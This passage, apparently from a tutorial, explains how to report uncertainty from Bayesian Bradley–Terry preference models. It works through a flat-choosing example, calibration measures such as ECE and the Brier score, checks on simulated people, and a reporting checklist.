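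| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Flat B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flat C | −1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −3.0 |

The summary for the reader could look like this. The 80% intervals leave out the highest and the lowest draw.

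| Flat | Mean gap to current flat (80% interval) | Better than current flat | Chosen over current flat | Best of the four | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.4) | 100% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.0) | 100% | 69% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0.3 (−2.0 to 3.0) | 50% | 51% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Current | 0 | – | – | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

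Readers easily confuse the probability that a flat is better with the probability that the person would choose it. A has a higher utility than B in nine of the ten draws, so the probability that A is better is 90%. But the utility gap is only about 0.3, so the person would choose A over B just 57% of the time. As answers accumulate, the first probability moves towards 0 or 100% unless the two utilities are equal, while the second settles at the rate at which the person actually chooses A over B. The software paper *bayesics* (2026) calls the probability that one option is better the probability of direction and lists it among the most important results of a Bayesian analysis.

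The same list includes the probability that a difference is too small to matter. In *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, Kruschke (2021) asks researchers who use this measure to state and justify what counts as too small, and notes that they should set the limits before seeing the results. If a researcher had decided to ignore any gap that keeps the probability of choosing either flat between 45% and 55%, the limits would be −0.2 and 0.2. The gap between A and B falls within these limits in three of the ten draws, so the probability that the two flats are practically equivalent is 30%.

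A choice probability should have an interval too. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) notes that MCMC draws provide one. The researcher applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the gap in each draw and takes the interval from the resulting probabilities. For A over the current flat, it runs from 69% to 80%, and for C, from 12% to 95%. Without the interval, a reader would take the 51% for C to mean that the person has almost no preference between C and the current flat, when the estimate is just very uncertain.

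### Ranks and the best option

Counting ranks within each draw keeps the relationships between the utilities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method for maximum-likelihood fits, which have no draws, that gives each option an interval. If n₁ of the other intervals lie entirely above an option's interval and n₂ lie entirely below it, that option ranks between n₁ + 1 and n − n₂ among the n options. Applied to the 80% intervals above, this method would place A anywhere from first to third, although A is first or second in every draw.

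Even large datasets can leave ranks uncertain. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) analysed 45 language models, each with more than 2,000 comparisons, and controlled the chance that at least one interval would miss a model's true rank. The intervals matched those on a public leaderboard for about half the models and were wider for the rest. If each of 100 flats has its own 95% interval, about five of the intervals will miss on average even when the utility model is right, so the researcher should say whether the 95% applies to each flat or to the whole list.

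A flat's probability of being best depends on what else is on the list. If a second flat almost identical to A came on the market, the two would split A's 60%, and each would be about as likely to be best as C, even though A hadn't changed. The average shortfall is more stable. It measures how far a flat's utility falls below the highest utility in each draw, averaged over the draws, and is 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.4 for C. Adding the near-copy would hardly change these numbers. The shortfall also shows how much the person could gain from answering more questions, since they would improve on A by 0.6 on average if they knew their utility function exactly.

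### Putting the draws on one scale

Before summarising the draws, the researcher has to give them a common zero, and the choice of zero affects every interval. The next table gives the 80% intervals for the same ten draws under three conventions.

| Flat | Current flat at 0 | Flat C at 0 | Average of the four at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 to 1.4 | −1.8 to 2.8 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 to 1.0 | −2.1 to 2.5 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
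| C | −2.0 to 3.0 | 0 | −1.8 to 1.7 |
| Current | 0 | −3.0 to 2.0 | −1.3 to 0.2 |

All three columns describe the same preferences, since the gap between any two flats in a given draw is the same in every column. But with C fixed at 0, every flat except C looks uncertain, even though C's utility relative to the others is the least certain. The person's current flat is often a good reference if the answers connect it well to the others. For a pair that doesn't include the reference, the researcher should report the gap between the two options directly.

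Ratings from separate fits aren't comparable, even when they share a reference. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry ratings separately for each judge and each set of contestants, with one rating fixed at zero, and warns against subtracting ratings from different fits. Two judges can have different preferences even if a contestant has the same rating in both of their fits.

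If the choice precision is 1 in every draw, rescaling the utilities to a common unit loses information, because the size of the gap between two options determines how likely the person is to choose the better one. Suppose one draw gives three flats utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 20, 10 and 0. Dividing each draw by the spread of its utilities makes the two identical. But before rescaling, the probability that the person chooses the top flat over the middle one is 73% in the first draw and 99.995% in the second, so rescaling hides a disagreement about how consistent the person is.

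Rescaling can also create uncertainty. If A's utility is exactly 1 higher than B's in every draw, but the spread over the whole list is 2 in some draws and 5 in others, dividing by the spread gives a gap of 0.5 or 0.2. A few unusual flats on the list could cause this, so the researcher has to say which options were used to calculate the spread. Choice probabilities should always be calculated from the original utilities, multiplied by each draw's precision if precision varies between draws.

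Rescaling makes more sense when the size of the utilities has no meaning, as in networks trained with hinge loss. For each network in their monotone ensemble, Wang and colleagues subtract the highest utility among the options the person has compared, then divide by the spread of the utilities over those options. Without this step, a network that produced large numbers would dominate the ensemble's mean and variance.

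This method sets each network's favourite option to zero, and the favourite may differ between networks. Suppose one network gives A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 1, 2 and 0. After rescaling, C is at −2.4 in both, so its utility seems to have no uncertainty, even though the gap between A and C is 2.4 in the first network and 1.2 in the second. The researcher should therefore report the gaps between options, even after rescaling.

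Wang and colleagues sampled a network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and plotted its uncertainty without a common scale. The plotted uncertainty was large even after 2,000 comparisons, when the fit was good, and they attribute this to the scale ambiguity. A reader can't tell from such a plot how much of the band reflects uncertainty about the shape of the utility function.

### Measures of calibration

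Held-out answers can show whether the predicted choice probabilities match what the person does. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Which flat comes first in a pair is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* enters every pair twice, once in each order and with the answer reversed.

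The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first option, and y is 1 if the person chose it and 0 otherwise. As with the ECE and the log score, lower is better. Suppose a person chooses the option a model favours in 15 of 20 held-out pairs. In ten pairs, the model gave its favoured option a probability of 60%, and the person chose that option in seven. In the other ten, the model gave it a probability of 90%, and the person chose it in eight.

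| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for ten favourites, 90% for ten | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.59 |
| 75% for every favourite | 0 | 0.188 | 0.56 |
| 50% for every option | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

A model that always predicts 50% has a perfect ECE but is useless. The Brier and log scores penalise it because they reward predictions that are both calibrated and informative. This difference explains how Zhou and Bıyık's Kalman filter could have the lowest ECE, measured with ten bins, while an ensemble had the lowest Brier score. A report that gives the ECE should also give the Brier or log score.

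*RewardUQ* adds a measure for the bounds:

bound error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0)

If the lower bounds in a bin average 75% and the person chose those options 70% of the time, the bin adds 0.05 times its share of the comparisons to the measure. Upper bounds need no separate measure, because the upper bound for A over B is 1 minus the lower bound for B over A. Very wide bounds can score well, so the average width of the bounds should be reported alongside this measure.

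### Calibrated pairs and wrong ranks

Good calibration on single answers doesn't show that the model uncertainty is right, because those predictions average over the draws. It also doesn't guarantee that the rank and best-option probabilities in the model table are correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose six possible orders each have a true probability of 1/6. A model gives 1/3 to the order A, B, C, 1/3 to its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Each item in a pair still has a 50% chance of ranking above the other, which matches the true probability, so the model is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it gives B a probability of 1/6 of being best, when the correct figure is 1/3.

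A utility model could easily make this kind of error. Suppose flats A, B and C are on the ground, fifth and tenth floors, and the answers don't show whether the person likes height. If the utility is nearly linear in height, most posterior draws rank the flats by height, in one direction or the other, so B is rarely the best. The model would therefore give a low probability to someone preferring a middle floor, even if it predicted pairs well on average.

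Thies and colleagues prove that calibration on complete rankings implies calibration on pairs and on the top places, but that calibration on pairs and calibration on the top places do not imply each other. They also tested several models on real rankings of films and German political parties, and a method that learned each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs. Calibration became poor when they converted this method's pair probabilities into one utility per item. Part of the method's original advantage may come from an extra calibration step applied to its pair probabilities.

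Their other experiment tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct answer among four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The published formula for the probability that an answer is best divides its raw score by the sum of the four raw scores. Under Bradley–Terry, it should use the exponentials of the scores, so if the code follows the published formula, these calibration figures are hard to interpret.

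The ECE is not useful for complete rankings. Fifteen films can be ordered in more than a trillion ways, so nearly every predicted probability is tiny, and so are the errors, even if the model is poor. Thies and colleagues recommend computing the ECE on pairs first. If it is above about 0.1, the model is clearly uncalibrated for longer rankings. Otherwise, the researcher can go on to sets of three or more.

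These checks use one ranking from each of many people. A single person has only one utility function, so nobody can observe how often the flats given a 60% probability of being best for that person turn out to be best. When studying one person, the researcher can run the check on simulated people instead.

### Too few answers to measure calibration

A small test set makes even a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated. Suppose the predicted probabilities for the favoured options are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, each one equals the true probability, and they are grouped into bins ten percentage points wide.

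| Held-out answers | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 0.09 |
| 600 | 0.03 |
| 6,000 | 0.01 |

When *RewardUQ* tuned its methods on about 1,000 validation pairs, it accepted only settings with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.05. With sixty answers, most models with perfect calibration would fail that test. The ECE also depends on the bin width, which the researcher chooses.

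With only 60 answers, a single bin is better. If the model's average confidence in its predicted choices is 80%, it should get about 48 answers right, with a standard deviation of about 3. A result of 40 would be strong evidence of overconfidence, while 45 would be weak evidence. This check can't detect a model that is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others, but 60 answers are too few to detect that reliably anyway.

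### Testing the intervals on simulated people

The earlier simulation check on samplers, which counts how many posterior draws fall below a known true value, can also test the intervals. A 90% interval for a utility gap should contain the true gap in 90% of simulations.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) applied both checks to 3,120 simulated problems and noted that draws that ignore the data can pass. If someone skipped the fitting and reported draws from the prior, their 90% intervals would still contain the truth 90% of the time. The paper therefore also checked how closely the posterior mean followed the true function, and found median correlations between 0.94 and 1.00. For a utility network, the researcher can report how much narrower the posterior intervals are than the prior's.

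Another test uses options that the simulated person likes equally. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) counted how often 99% intervals wrongly indicated a difference between such options. Two of the three methods did so slightly less than 1% of the time, as they should, and a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry did so only about 0.1% of the time. The lower rate isn't necessarily a flaw, although the paper treats it as one. A prior centred on equal utilities pulls small differences towards zero, so a Bayesian interval can make fewer errors on equally liked options and still contain the true difference 99% of the time on average over the utility functions in the prior.

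No interval covers every source of uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* computed its intervals by resampling the recorded comparisons 200 times, and says they don't account for new texts, new training runs, a different judge or a different choice of pairings. It also warns that comparisons which share a prompt may not be independent. Posterior intervals for a utility function are limited too, because they assume that the choice model, the network and the prior are right and that the person's preferences won't change over time.

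### A reporting checklist

Researchers often leave out details readers need to judge a Bayesian analysis. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied articles in which 56% didn't give the settings of the prior, 57% didn't mention checking the chains for convergence, and 88% didn't test how the prior affected the results. In medicine, *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* found that 21 of 37 articles stated the values of the prior and 11 reported a sensitivity analysis.

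Several published checklists cover how to report posterior uncertainty. *A tutorial on the what, why, and how of Bayesian analysis* lists the seven items of ROBUST, the shortest checklist: the prior, its justification, a sensitivity analysis, the statistical model, the method of computation, an average for each result, and a standard deviation or interval. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* recommends reporting the type of prior distribution and its exact parameter values. Kruschke's guidelines, the most detailed of the three, have six steps, from explaining the model to posting code that runs on someone else's computer.

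Kruschke recommends that a report give convergence statistics for every derived quantity, which for a utility network means the utility gaps and choice probabilities, and that it state which kind of interval it uses. A highest-density interval contains the most probable values, and Kruschke recommends an effective sample size of at least 10,000 for stable limits. An equal-tailed interval, which cuts off the same probability at each end, needs fewer draws. Another advantage is that applying the Bradley–Terry formula to its limits for a utility gap gives the correct limits for the choice probability.

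General guidelines don't cover the comparison graph or options unlike those in the questions. The list below adds them.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Answers | Who answered and when; the number of answers, distinct pairs, repeats and ties; any discarded answers and why |
| Choice of pairs | Random or active selection, and the rule for it; the number of options compared; the number of separate pieces in the comparison graph; features that always differ together |
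| Choice model | The formula, choice precision and lapse rate; how often the person contradicted themselves, next to how often the model predicts they would |
| Network and prior | The architecture; the type of prior and its exact settings; the reason for it; the range of utility gaps and the rate of contradictions it implies |
| Sensitivity | The main conclusions under a narrower prior, a wider one and one of a different kind |
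| Computation | Software versions and random seeds; R̂ and effective sample size for each reported quantity; for an ensemble or other substitute, the uncertainty it leaves out |
| Results | The option at zero and the unit; utility gaps with the type and probability of the interval; the probabilities of being better, being chosen and being best |
| Held-out scores | Which answers the researcher held out and how many; the log or Brier score with its standard error, next to the score of a linear function |
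| Options far from the data | Which of the scored options differ most from those in the answers, and how much the answers narrowed their intervals |
| Materials | Code that runs as posted, and the answers themselves if privacy allows |

For an option far from the data, the researcher can compare the standard deviation of its utility gap to the current flat before and after the answers. Suppose this standard deviation was 2.5 for every flat under the prior. In the ten draws above, it has fallen to 0.3 for flat A but only to 2.3 for flat C. The estimate for C therefore comes mostly from the prior, and the report should say so.

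This comparison depends on the posterior being wide where there are no answers, and an ensemble trained with ordinary weight decay may be narrow there. The report should also include a measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as the distance from each flat's description to that of the nearest flat the person has compared. If the person only compared flats with rents between £800 and £1,200, a reader should know that before trusting an estimate for a flat at £2,000.
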